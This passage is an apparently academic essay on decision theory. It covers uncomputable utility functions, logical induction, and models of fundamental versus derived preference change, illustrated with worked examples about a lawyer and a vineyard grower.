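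Demski's counterexample is a version of the procrastination paradox. An agent has a button that she can press on any day. Her utility is 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. The string for a world has a 1 on the day she presses and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a program could calculate her utility to within 1. Given the string of all zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 after reading, say, the first thousand digits. But it would print the same number for a world in which she presses on day 1,001, and there it would be wrong by about 20. No program can avoid this, so the utility function is not computable, even though it can be described in one sentence.

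The agent can still have expectations and update them. In Demski's illustration, she begins with a credence of 1/4 that she will press on the first day, 1/8 that she will press on the second, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Each day she doesn't press, she conditions on that fact. Her expected utility is 20 times her credence that she will ever press, minus 10.

| Days without a press | Credence that she will ever press | Expected utility |
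|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

Every number in the table takes a moment to calculate. Since pressing at once is worth 10, she would of course press at once.

Two other ways of writing down the worlds make the utility function easy to compute, but each has a problem. The first uses only two worlds, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". Demski answered that this description is too coarse for an agent who observes the button one day at a time. The second puts an extra digit at the front of each string, 1 for worlds in which she presses and 0 for the world in which she never does. The string that starts with 1 and continues with zeros forever then describes no world.

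The example counts against computability, but not against the other two claims of reductive utility. The agent has a definite utility function, 10 for some worlds and −10 for one. It is the same on every day in the table, and only her credences change. Demski later acknowledged that the essay had conflated separate points and set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". His more careful claim was that an uncomputable utility function seems strange if an agent must start from it, but natural if she starts from coherent expectations about events.

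Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents and learning, questioned even this in a review of the essay, asking how often a utility function will be uncomputable while all the expectations an agent needs are computable. Suppose someone generates a computer program by tossing a coin for each digit of its code, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. The chance of a press on any particular day is computable, because a program can read only finitely many digits of its code in n steps, and one can run every possible beginning for that long. But the chance that the button ever goes down is the chance that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Running more programs for longer gives better lower bounds but doesn't reveal how far they are from the true value.

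Demski's agent avoids the problem because her starting credences already include a probability of never pressing the button. Kosoy's agent has to derive that probability from her credences about individual days, which she cannot do. Jeffrey's theory does not help her, because it requires coherent expectations but gives no method of finding them. Demski had warned that his illustration did not address the hard logical issues, for which he relied on logical induction.

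### A market in sentences

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π may reasonably be unsure whether it is a 7, but the laws of probability do not allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. An agent who obeys the laws must be at least as confident of a statement as of anything that implies it, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The ordinary Dutch book test also rules out the uncertainty, since a bookmaker who has done the calculation can win money from anyone who has not.

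*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al. 2016) weakens the test. It treats an agent's credences as market prices for shares in sentences, which pay out like the $1 tickets in a Dutch book. Each day a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the agent's prices. A trader exploits the market if, across all valuations of its shares consistent with the theorems proved so far, its losses stay within a fixed limit while its gains can grow without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy exploits it. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

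The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adding more every day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. This is very different from conditioning because, as Demski has pointed out, more than one set of prices may meet that condition, and the new prices are not evidence about which the agent had an earlier opinion. Logical induction is a worked-out example of what he calls fluid updates.

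The main evidence that the standard is good is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that it has ten others. For example, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each possible value of a digit a credence of about 10%. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also makes no decisions, even about which questions to work on.

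An inductor can have expectations about quantities as well as credences in sentences. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, whether or not anyone knows which. "The positive number whose square is 9" is an example. To form an expectation about a variable between 0 and 1, the inductor averages its credences that the variable exceeds each of a series of evenly spaced values. If its credences that the variable exceeds 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its expectation is 0.7. Over time it uses more closely spaced values.

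Demski proposes that utility should be such a variable, and that nothing else is needed to replace the utility function. In the button example, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, utility is "1 if she ever presses, otherwise 0". This defines exactly one number, even if nobody can prove which, and the agent's expectation of it is her credence that she will ever press. She can calculate that credence every day without evaluating any worlds.

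This partly answers Kosoy. An inductor can always compute an expectation of the probability that a random program halts, but in the long run this expectation settles above the true value. It cannot stay too low, because whenever a program halts there is a proof that it does. But some programs never halt and cannot be proved not to, and the inductor continues to give some credence to their halting. An agent who relied on its estimate would therefore remain too hopeful about the button. Demski accepts errors of this kind. If waiting brings some real benefit, he says, an agent based on logical induction may put off pressing forever while believing that she will press eventually. No one can prove to her that she won't, so her belief is as consistent as a belief in non-standard numbers (infinitely large "whole numbers" that the usual axioms of arithmetic do not exclude). She has examined her own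 decision-making as well as she can, but she is mistaken, and most people would still want her to press the button.

### Trust in later reasoning

A logical inductor assigns credences to claims about its own future prices. Its credences and its expectations of variables approximately satisfy the martingale condition, with an error that tends to zero as the days pass. If utility is a logically uncertain variable, today's evaluation therefore already includes every predictable revision. The agent may be sure that her evaluation will change, but she cannot expect it to rise or to fall.

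The stronger property that Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust resembles van Fraassen's Reflection. For a sentence X, a later day m and a number p, it requires roughly that

P(X given that the credence in X on day m is above p) ≥ p

where P stands for the inductor's present credences. Reflection itself would be too strong for an agent who can think about sentences that refer to her own credences. Let X be the sentence "On day m, my credence in X will be below one half." If her credence on that day is one half or more, X is false. So on learning that her later credence was 0.6, she ought to reject X outright, whereas Reflection tells her to adopt 0.6. The paper avoids the paradox by blurring the threshold. A credence slightly above p counts only partly as being above it, and the inductor's price for X comes to hover so close to one half that it cannot tell in advance on which side the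 price will fall.

An inductor trusts the prices that its own procedure would produce, which may differ from the prices its computer displays tomorrow. Demski notes that a cosmic ray could corrupt the computer, and the inductor would have no reason to defer to the result. Two inductors also do not have to trust each other about everything. Demski believes they come to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback, although the theorem he cites for this is unpublished. On sentences that nobody can prove or refute, one inductor may never have reason to defer to another, even one that has thought for far longer. If some questions of value are like those sentences, two people could both reason without error and end up with different values.

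*Radical Probabilism* applies the same attitude to a person's own values, in closing advice headed "Don't Be So Realist About Your Own Utility Function". A realist in this sense thinks she already has a true utility function, which reflection gradually uncovers. Demski suggests that she instead base her values on her trust in an ongoing process of reasoning. She can't write down in advance what she will care about after another year's thought, because that depends on thinking she has not yet done. Suppose the grower decides, after long reflection, that an excellent crop matters less to her than she used to think. A realist has to ask which figure, the old or the new, misstates her real values. On Demski's view, she can accept the new figure because of how she reached it.

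The mathematics does not determine which processes deserve this trust. When a reader asked how trust in a well-conducted process follows from the axioms, Demski replied that it does not, though he considers it the sensible interpretation of them.

### The case in four premises

Taken together, the two essays suggest an argument that Demski does not set out in so many words.

1. A rational agent evaluates propositions, and she can do so without evaluating complete worlds.
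2. Thinking changes her evaluations, in ways she cannot predict.
3. Her evaluations can be coherent, at one time and over time, without a fixed utility function behind them.
4. A theory of rational agency should assume nothing that coherence does not require.

Therefore, a theory of rational agency should not assume that an agent has a fixed utility function.

Demski says that both essays mostly communicate insights that Jeffrey seems to have had decades earlier. This is true of evaluating propositions without worlds and of rationally changing one's mind without certain evidence. The argument from computability and logical induction are later additions. Logical induction was developed after Jeffrey's death, and Demski uses it to explain what coherence over time means.

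**Evaluating propositions.** People differ in how they describe their own deliberation. One of Demski's critics reported that he considers how likely an action's various consequences are and how good each would be, then combines the two. He found this much closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's account than to Jeffrey's. Another reader, choosing between a video game, some work and the piano, noticed no such division. He pictured what each would be like, with no further step of assigning a value.

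The premise does not depend on who is right, because Jeffrey's framework can accommodate both. Anyone who has credences and a utility function on worlds can calculate the desirability of each proposition as its expected utility. The first reader's approach also needs outcomes that include everything he cares about, and no one imagines outcomes in such detail. Savage's remedy was to apply his theory to "small worlds", such as the decision whether to break another egg into an omelette. Demski replies that a person sometimes finds a small world too small and has to extend it, and that her separate small worlds must also agree with one another. An account of how they agree would look much like Jeffrey's theory.

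**Thinking changes evaluations.** Few would dispute this as a description of people, but evaluations can change because beliefs change or because underlying values do. The agent with the button lowers her evaluation of her prospects every day, though her underlying values don't change. A mathematician who comes to expect less from a line of research may be doing the same. A defender of fixed utility functions can accept any number of such cases, because expected utility is supposed to change with belief. Thinking is a problem for a fixed utility function only if it changes what the agent cares about and that change is rational.

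Demski gave his best example in discussion with Kosoy. He imagined someone who thinks the outlooks of classical economics and the hippies each get something right. The two outlooks mostly concern different things, so she cannot combine their values by taking an average. She has philosophical work to do, and Demski saw no reason to assume that the work ever ends in a function of some definite set of entities. Kosoy agreed that human preferences change, but she took this to show that humans are only partly coherent. She saw no reason why any natural mathematical formalism should yield a way to reconcile economists with hippies. On her view, how people's preferences change is a fact about people, which an observer has to learn like any other. To answer her, Demski would need to say what makes one way of reconciling the two outlooks better than another. Logical induction provides such a standard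 for arithmetic, where a bad reasoner eventually loses money to a trader who reasons better.

The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms ensure coherence at a single time without mentioning worlds. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a utility function can always be added afterwards. Given the P and Q of Bolker's theorem, standard results in measure theory can be used to construct a space of points and a function on those points whose average over each proposition is that proposition's desirability. Demski had heard of such a construction but had not been able to find it. The points are not describable worlds, and the function may well be uncomputable, so his point that an agent has no use for it still holds. But an agent who satisfies the axioms always behaves as if she had some utility function at that moment, and the serious question is whether it has to stay the same over time.

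Kosoy objected that the essay contained no answer to this. She wrote that a complete theory would specify the language in which agents form propositions and the rule by which they update desirabilities on what they observe, and would include a proof that agents who follow the rule do well. She had the impression that Demski believed logical induction could provide all this, but he had not shown it.

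The gap is real and has two sources. First, the criterion for logical induction concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. The criterion alone therefore places no constraint on an agent with a finite life. She could value spoiled grapes above excellent ones on Mondays and below them on Tuesdays all her life. One could require her to follow the published algorithm, but its guarantees also take effect only eventually, and nobody has useful bounds on how long they take.

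The other source is that shares in statements about value may never pay out. If a formula defines the agent's utility, deduction can settle these statements like any others. But then the formula is fixed, and she can revise only her beliefs about which number it picks out. If no formula defines her utility, the market has no more basis for its prices than an ordinary bookmaker would. Demski has suggested that an agent might receive many kinds of feedback, including abstract judgements about value that are hard to apply to particular cases, and keep her evaluations as coherent as possible in the meantime. These judgements would settle bets about value as proofs settle bets about arithmetic. The proposal fits the way people reflect and gives traders something to bet on. But the judgements are only as reliable as their source, whereas a proof is correct whatever the agent thinks of it.

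Demski told Kosoy he wanted to capture all preferences that no one can exploit, so as not to rule out any that people really have. Kosoy distrusts generality for its own sake. She would rather start with computable utility functions, the simplest interesting case, because theorists do not yet understand even those thoroughly. More general utility functions can also leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose that pressing a button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10. Pressing a day later is then always better, so no plan is best. With continuous utility functions on infinite strings of digits, Kosoy can usually guarantee that a best plan exists. Demski would settle for a limit on how much an agent loses through its mistakes, which is the kind of guarantee logical induction offers for beliefs. He admitted he had not yet shown that such a guarantee is available for values.

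Kosoy also has a rival solution to the original problem of how an agent can keep her values while her understanding of physics changes. Kosoy applies the utility function to the world as described in the agent's own terms. Someone who cares about people has a rough model of what a person is, and learning physics gives her a more detailed account of how the things in that model behave. Kosoy's technical version, infra-Bayesian physicalism, replaces single probabilities with sets of them and judges a plan by the worst expected result in the set. Its main drawback is a "monotonicity principle", under which, roughly, an agent can never consider an additional computation bad in itself. It still shows that a changing picture of the world does not force anyone to give up utility functions. Demski replied with the example of people who value beautiful things that nobody will ever see. It is hard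 to say in whose terms, and about which objects, one should state that value. Kosoy thought the example too ill-defined to count against her view.

In the same discussions, Demski conceded that his first essay had not really made a case against utility functions, only a case that there may be a more useful alternative to one view that includes them. The four-premise argument supports a conclusion of about the same strength. It gives a reason not to build a fixed utility function into the definition of a rational agent, but no reason to deny that a particular agent has one. The argument is compatible with the possibility that the grower has had the same utility function since childhood.

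## Three things that revising a utility function can mean

Almost any of a person's desires can change while her utility function stays the same. Suppose a lawyer works for ten years towards a partnership at her firm, then stops wanting it, turns down the offer and trains as a teacher. Three different things may have happened, and only one of them is a change in her fundamental utilities, which are the values she assigns to fully specified outcomes.

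She may have changed her mind about what partners do. Suppose a partnership is worth 100 to her if it brings interesting cases and 20 if it brings mostly administration, while teaching is worth 60. When her credence in interesting cases was 0.75, the partnership had a desirability of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. After she saw how two newly promoted friends spent their days, her credence fell to 0.25 and the desirability to 40. This is a derived change, because the new desirability follows from her new beliefs and old utilities.

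Or she may always have known what partners do but misjudged how much she cared about it. She mistook her pleasure in her parents' pride for a love of the work. A few months as acting partner bored her, and she concluded that she had never valued the job as highly as she thought. In this case, which is self-discovery, her fundamental utilities stayed the same while her estimate of them improved.

She may also have made neither mistake. She knew the job and wanted it, but after recovering from a serious illness she no longer cared about it. This is a fundamental change. Her old evaluation was not an estimate of anything, so it was not a poor estimate of her new one.

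The choice is the same in each case, but the lawyer's later attitudes would differ. If only her beliefs had changed, she would reconsider once the firm hired a manager to take over the administration. In the other two cases she would not. After self-discovery she would think she had spent ten years on a mistake, but after a fundamental change she need not think so. A defender of fixed utility functions can accept self-discovery as readily as derived change. Demski's own model describes self-discovery, since a formula defines the agent's utility and she is unsure which number it picks out. But his advice to stop being a realist about one's utility function makes sense only if some changes are fundamental.

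### Keeping tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists can explain apparent changes of taste without supposing that any taste has changed. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On their reading of the Latin proverb, this is why people do not argue about tastes, just as they do not argue about the Rocky Mountains.

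Stigler and Becker's case is mainly about method. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has not explained it, because tastes might change in any way and the explanation would fit whatever people did. If tastes are fixed, the economist has to look for a change in prices or incomes, and the theory of demand limits what such a change can do. Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, because it is a claim about the world. They apply it to addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, which seem to be hard cases for it.

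Stigler and Becker's main device is to distinguish what people buy from what they value. People use purchases, time and skill to produce what they call commodities, and only commodities enter the utility function. On their account, someone who seems to acquire a taste for music by listening to a lot of it values "music appreciation" exactly as she always did, but the listening has made her better at producing it. Suppose an hour of listening gives a novice one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. Each unit now takes her half as much time, so she wants more units. Her listening time rises by half if she now wants three times as many units, but falls by a quarter if she wants only one and a half times as many.

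Heroin use, by contrast, makes a person less able to produce euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If her demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price, she uses more heroin over time while enjoying less euphoria. Stigler and Becker infer that insensitivity to price causes addiction, rather than resulting from it. They also predict that a tax will only slightly reduce addicts' use of a harmful drug but will sharply reduce their consumption of something whose enjoyment grows with practice.

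The same device can explain some versions of the lawyer's story. Stigler and Becker explain fashion as a pursuit of social distinction, which is scarce, so one person's gain is largely other people's loss. Perhaps a partnership would have set the lawyer apart when she was thirty, but now half her friends are partners. Or perhaps she has too few working years left to make learning to run a department worthwhile. In either case she wants what she always wanted, but the partnership has become a worse way to get it. These are derived changes, although they come from a change in her circumstances rather than the correction of a false belief.

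But nobody can observe units of appreciation. Suppose that h hours of listening are worth a × s × h to someone, where a measures her taste for appreciation and s her skill at producing it. Doubling a has the same effect on what she does as doubling s. The explanation has content only because Stigler and Becker restrict s, which grows with past listening, and probably faster in educated people. That is reasonable for music, since people do learn to follow a fugue. To explain the lawyer's change in this way, one would have to suppose that her illness destroyed her skill at turning partnerships into satisfaction, and it is hard to see how losing that skill would differ from ceasing to care about partnerships.

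In *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley examines the claim that fixed and universal tastes are enough to explain behaviour. He compares three models that differ in what they allow to vary.

| Model | What may change | What stays fixed | The lawyer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and desires | She learns for certain that partners mostly do administration |
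| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires | The mood of the office makes her doubt that partners enjoy their work |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | None of these three | She stops caring about the job after her illness |

The first two models also cover self-discovery if "I value the partnership highly" counts as something the lawyer can have beliefs about. Only generalised conditioning allows for a fundamental change. Bradley doubts that the narrower models can make up for their limits by being less arbitrary. A theorist who keeps tastes fixed in every case has to make assumptions about underlying beliefs, and these may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace and no better constrained by evidence.

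This seems a fair answer to the claim that fixed tastes are always the better explanation. But generalised conditioning gains its scope by saying less. Given that the lawyer's fundamental desires have changed in some respect, it works out what else must change, and it does not say why they changed. That may be all Bradley wants from it. He had already proposed, in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), to treat a change of preference as a matter of making up one's mind, and not as the mechanical output of intrinsic desires and new information. (The model also has limits of its own, since it does not cover an agent who hears of an option for the first time.)

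### Finding out what one wants

In 1975, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced a formal model of self-discovery called adaptive utility. The agent is uncertain about her own utility function and gets evidence about it from her experiences. So when she plans a series of decisions, she has to consider what she will learn about her tastes from each one. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) describes early exploration as an investment that yields information.

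The lawyer's case shows how the investment works. Suppose she has ten working years left and knows that each year of teaching is worth 60 to her. Her credence is 0.4 that a year as a partner is worth 100 and 0.6 that it is worth 20, so its expected value is 52. If she had to choose once and for all, she would teach, for a total of 600. But if she can try the partnership for a year and then decide, her expected total is higher. If a year as a partner turns out to be worth 100, she stays and gets 1,000. If it turns out to be worth 20, she switches to teaching and gets 20 + 9 × 60 = 560. Her expected total is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 560 = 736, so she should try the partnership even though she expects to enjoy the first year less than she would enjoy teaching.

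A lawyer who takes the partnership and leaves after a year may look inconsistent to an onlooker. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, recount that other theorists had responded to inconsistent choices by letting utility itself vary at random. In adaptive utility, the lawyer is consistent because she maximises the expected value of one utility function throughout. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, describes the approach as a generalisation of Bayesian decision theory to agents whose preferences are initially uncertain, and adds that it had received little attention and that nobody had explored its foundations. The example depends on the foundational assumption that the lawyer can measure both possible utility functions on the same scale, which she must do to average 100 and 20.

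It also depends on there being something to find out. The trial year is useful because the value she discovers in it will also apply in the other nine. If the year might change what she values, she has to plan for that change as well as for what she might discover.

Her behaviour may not show which of these she expects. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) includes a way to measure how fast someone learns about her taste. It uses data about her choices to derive her ranking of menus, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. The ranking meets a condition called Strong Dominance once she has no uncertainty left about her future taste, and violates it until then. Until then, she has a reason to keep her options open, because she does not yet know what she will want. But she has the same reason if she thinks her tastes may change, even if she knows exactly what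 they are now.

### Changes that teach nothing

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, argue that some changes involve no learning in any ordinary sense. Their examples include a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a workaholic who changes priorities after an illness. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. If two options match on every motivating dimension, she is indifferent between them. A dimension that begins to motivate her can change her preference between two options only if they differ on it. Dietrich and List make these conditions precise and prove that, if at least three dimensions can make a difference, an option's utility is the sum of its values on the dimensions that currently motivate her.

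Suppose only status and pay motivate the lawyer before her illness. The partnership is worth 45 for status and 35 for pay, a total of 80, and teaching is worth 30 for each, a total of 60. She already knows how many hours partners work, but after the illness time at home matters to her too, which adds 5 to the partnership and 40 to teaching. The totals are now 85 and 100, so her preference has reversed.

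Dietrich and List support their view by noting that a dimension can stop motivating someone as well as start. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring about the hardships of poverty while remembering every fact about them, and gaining information is not normally reversible in this way. A critic could object that the model keeps the values on each dimension fixed, so the 40 points for time at home were already there for the lawyer to discover. But those points had no influence on her before her illness, and if she had said then that time at home did not motivate her, she would have been right.

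News can also cause a fundamental change. Suppose the lawyer learns from a letter that her brother has died, and the news makes her lose interest in her career. She has learned nothing about the work of partners, and the letter is no evidence that she never really wanted to be one. A change counts as derived only if the new belief gives her a reason for the new preference, based on what she already values.

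### Redescribing the change as learning

A defender of fixed utility functions can reply that the illness did teach the lawyer something, namely which evaluation she was going to reach. Let w be an outcome, and let a new variable t stand for the evaluation she will eventually have. Write u_t for the utility function that goes with each value of t. Then a single function covers them all:

U(w, t) = u_t(w)

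U never changes, and the lawyer's fundamental change becomes a discovery about herself. Before her illness she does not know t, so she values each outcome at the average of its possible later values, weighted by her credences about t. Afterwards she knows t and values each outcome at u_t(w).

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) develops a similar construction rigorously. It starts from an agent whose preferences have gaps and treats each way of completing her ranking as a possible state of her "internal world". When she settles a new comparison, she conditions on it as she would on a fact about the external world, and her utility function stays the same. But every completed ranking keeps the comparisons she has already made. Conditioning can therefore fill gaps in her preferences but cannot reverse a preference, so it cannot represent the lawyer's reversal.

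U can represent reversals only under a restriction. Suppose the lawyer, before her illness, values the partnership at 80, teaching at 60 and her present job at 0. She also knows she may become disenchanted, in which case the partnership will be worth only 20 to her. Assume the outcome she gets gives her no evidence about t.

| Evaluation | Partnership | Teaching | Present job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 | 60 | 0 |
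| Later, if she stays the same | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Later, if disenchanted | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Later, if keener | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| Average of "same" and "disenchanted" | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Average of "keener" and "disenchanted" | 80 | 60 | 0 |

If she is equally likely to stay the same or become disenchanted, and nothing else can happen, U gives the partnership 50 and teaching 60. U then misdescribes her as already preferring to teach. U describes her correctly if she is instead equally likely to become disenchanted or keener. In general, the redescription preserves her present evaluations only if they are the average of the possible later ones. This is the martingale condition applied to utilities. Nothing guarantees that an actual agent satisfies it, and whether a rational agent ought to is a separate question.

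Taking these averages also presupposes a common scale. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so dividing all the disenchanted lawyer's numbers by ten would not change her preferences. Her figures would then be 2, 6 and 0, and averaging them with those of the lawyer who stays the same would give 41 for the partnership and 33 for teaching. The partnership would again rank above teaching, as it does at present, but the strengths of preference would be different. At present the lawyer would give up teaching for any chance of the partnership better than 75%, whereas by the new average the chance would have to be better than about 80%.

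Dividing the numbers by ten has the same effect as making disenchantment ten times less likely relative to the alternative, because only the product of credence and scale affects the average. An observer could not tell whether the lawyer thinks disenchantment is improbable or gives little weight to what she would want if it happened. To choose a scale, one has to assume something about how her possible evaluations compare, for example that teaching would mean as much to her in either case.

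Suppose the lawyer wants the partnership now but is certain that she will stop wanting it within ten years, as everyone she knows has done. If every later evaluation she considers possible ranks teaching above the partnership, any weighted average of them will too, whatever scale we choose. Her current preference for the partnership therefore cannot be an average of those evaluations. She is not waiting to find out what she values, so her change is a counterexample to the claim that fundamental change always reduces to self-discovery.

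It is much easier to defend when nobody saw the change coming. Before her illness the lawyer may have had no opinion about t, which leaves the theorist free to supply one. If she gives her actual later evaluation a credence of p, which can be any number between 0 and 1, the average comes out right as long as the only alternative was

(present evaluation − p × later evaluation) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.5, this gives the keener evaluation in the table, 140 for the partnership and 60 for teaching. With p at 0.1, the partnership needs to be worth only about 87. The formula would have worked equally well if the lawyer had come to love the partnership twice as much, or to loathe teaching. Because this redescription would fit any change in what she wants, it doesn't explain any of them. Stigler and Becker made the same complaint about unstable tastes.

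Changes of belief allow the same manoeuvre. Suppose the grower's credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for no reason she can name. One can invent a piece of evidence, E, and stipulate that E was certain to occur if rain was coming and had a probability of 2/7 otherwise. Conditioning on E then gives

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

If there are finitely many possibilities, such an E exists for every change of credence that does not raise any possibility from zero. So we can describe every such change as Bayesian conditioning, but if E has no other role, this description adds nothing to the statement that her credence doubled.

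Sometimes, however, an investigator can find evidence behind a change of credence. The grower may have half noticed the sky darkening, and anyone can check whether dark skies tend to come before rain. Investigators can sometimes find similar evidence about t. If the lawyer had avoided partners' meetings for years and spent her weekends tutoring, those habits were signs of what she valued before she changed her mind, and the hypothesis of self-discovery explains them.

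We can also ask where different experiences would have led her. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats a consumer's values as something she forms through experience. On this view, the fixed tastes of Stigler and Becker belong to a consumer whose learning has already settled. In the general case, her surroundings change faster than her values can settle, so her values may depend on the history of her experience. If the lawyer would have come to prefer teaching by almost any route, that is some evidence that she was finding out what she already valued. It isn't conclusive, since nearly everyone who takes enough heroin ends up craving it, and few people would say the craving was there to be discovered. But suppose she would still have wanted the partnership at sixty if she had stayed healthy, and nothing she did before her illness suggested otherwise. Then there was nothing about t for her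 to learn until the illness made it true.

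## Rules for revising desirabilities

When someone comes to find one thing more or less desirable, the desirability of other things usually changes too. For example, a lawyer who no longer wants to become a partner has less reason to welcome a dinner invitation from the senior partner. A rule for revising desirabilities specifies how to calculate these further effects from the initial change, much as Jeffrey conditioning does for credences.

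Jeffrey wrote little on the subject. *A note on the kinematics of preference* (Jeffrey 1977) replies to a puzzle from Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker. Suppose the lawyer, while she still has her old ambitions, receives an offer and is 50% sure that she will accept it. Accepting has a desirability of 4 and refusing −4, so the tautology has a desirability of 0. She then decides to accept and becomes certain that she will. Accepting is no longer news to her, so its desirability drops to 0, and she has apparently lost her reason for accepting by deciding to accept.

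In "The Kinematics of Belief and Desire" (2007), Bradley traces the puzzle to a confusion between an agent's attitudes before and after she deliberates. Suppose her decision raises her credence that she will accept to 0.9. Her old desirabilities, 4 for accepting and −4 for refusing, now average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) = 3.2. Subtracting 3.2 from each returns the tautology to 0 and leaves accepting at 0.8 and refusing at −7.2. Accepting is now less of a surprise, but it is still 8 points better than refusing. If her credence reaches 1, refusing is no longer a possibility for her. Jeffrey's answer was that she is then indifferent only because she is in fact accepting.

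Bradley reads the 3.2 as the amount by which the world has turned out better than the agent expected. He subtracts the same amount from every cell of the partition because a change in how likely the cells are should not affect how much the agent prefers one to another. For example, if a lecturer would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic, a rumour about which course he will get should not change the strength of that preference. Bradley's 2007 paper covers only preference changes caused by changes in belief. *Preference Kinematics* (Bradley 2009) also allows the agent's degrees of desire for the cells to change.

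### Conditional desirability

The grower's daughter may one day take over the vineyard. The grower thinks this is as likely as not and would welcome it, so "she takes over" (A) has a desirability of 4 and "she does not" has −4. Suppose the daughter writes that she is coming home to work for the summer (X). This would be a good sign, since the grower's credence in A given X is 0.8. The grower would also enjoy the summer for its own sake. A summer at home followed by a takeover has a desirability of 6, and a summer at home without one has −3.

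To separate the pleasure of the summer from the value of the takeover, Bradley defines the conditional desirability of X given A. With the tautology at 0, it is

V(X given A) = V(X and A) − V(A)

For the grower this is 6 − 4 = 2, and V(X given not-A) is −3 − (−4) = 1. The summer is worth a little more to her if her daughter will also be learning the trade.

Bradley's rough argument for this definition treats desirabilities as fair prices for making propositions true. The grower would pay 6 for the summer and the takeover together, and 4 for the takeover alone. If she would pay only 1 for the summer on the supposition that the takeover happens, a trader could sell her both together for 6 and buy them back separately for 5. Bradley concedes that truths are hard to buy and that the value of money is not linear.

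In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley distinguishes a conditional desirability, which is an attitude the agent has now, from the attitude the agent would acquire on learning that the condition held. For example, someone may prefer white wine to red on the supposition that her hosts are serving fish. If she phones them and they say they are, she should then prefer white, provided the call has not affected her in some other way, such as by putting her off the dinner.

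Jeffrey and Joyce used a different definition, on which V(X given A) is V(X and A). On this definition, supposing that A is true does not change how desirable A is, which *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* calls the Invariance assumption. The assumption has some plausibility, since people stay glad about things they have long known. We cannot use preferences to decide between the definitions, because both rank white wine above red given fish exactly when the agent prefers white wine with fish to red wine with fish. Bradley prefers subtraction partly because it lets an agent change her attitude to A while her attitudes given A stay the same. One of his examples is a woman who decides to get fit and begins to welcome a long walk to work. Her attitude to phoning her mother, on the supposition that she takes the walk, need not change. But "I walk and phone my mother" becomes more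 desirable, so Jeffrey and Joyce's definition implies that her conditional attitude has changed.

### How a change spreads

Suppose the agent's attitudes to the cells of a partition A₁, …, Aₙ change, giving her new credences P′ and new desirabilities V′. Conditional desirability is rigid if V′(X given Aᵢ) = V(X given Aᵢ) for every cell Aᵢ and every proposition X compatible with it. The desirabilities of propositions that imply the same cell then rise or fall together.

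The new desirability of X then follows from the averaging rule. V′(X) must be the average of the values V′(X and Aᵢ), each weighted by P′(Aᵢ given X). By the definition of conditional desirability, V′(X and Aᵢ) is V′(X given Aᵢ) + V′(Aᵢ), and rigidity allows us to put the old conditional desirability in place of the new one. The result is

V′(X) = Σᵢ [V(X given Aᵢ) + V′(Aᵢ)] × P′(Aᵢ given X)

where Σᵢ means the sum over all the cells. Cells incompatible with X have zero weight and drop out. Together with Jeffrey conditioning for the credences, this rule makes up Bradley's generalised conditioning.

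Now suppose the grower comes to prefer that her daughter not take over, though she has learned nothing new about her daughter or the wine trade. The desirability of the takeover falls to −2 and that of its negation rises to 2, while her credences stay the same. A summer at home had a desirability of 0.8 × (2 + 4) + 0.2 × (1 − 4) = 4.2. It now has a desirability of 0.8 × (2 − 2) + 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6.

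| News | Credence in a takeover, given the news | Old desirability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes over | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| She does not take over | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Summer at home | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Summer at home, then a takeover | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Summer at home, no takeover | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The grower still looks forward to the summer, but it is now a sign of something she does not want. When credences stay fixed, as they do here, the rule reduces to the old desirability plus the average shift in the cells:

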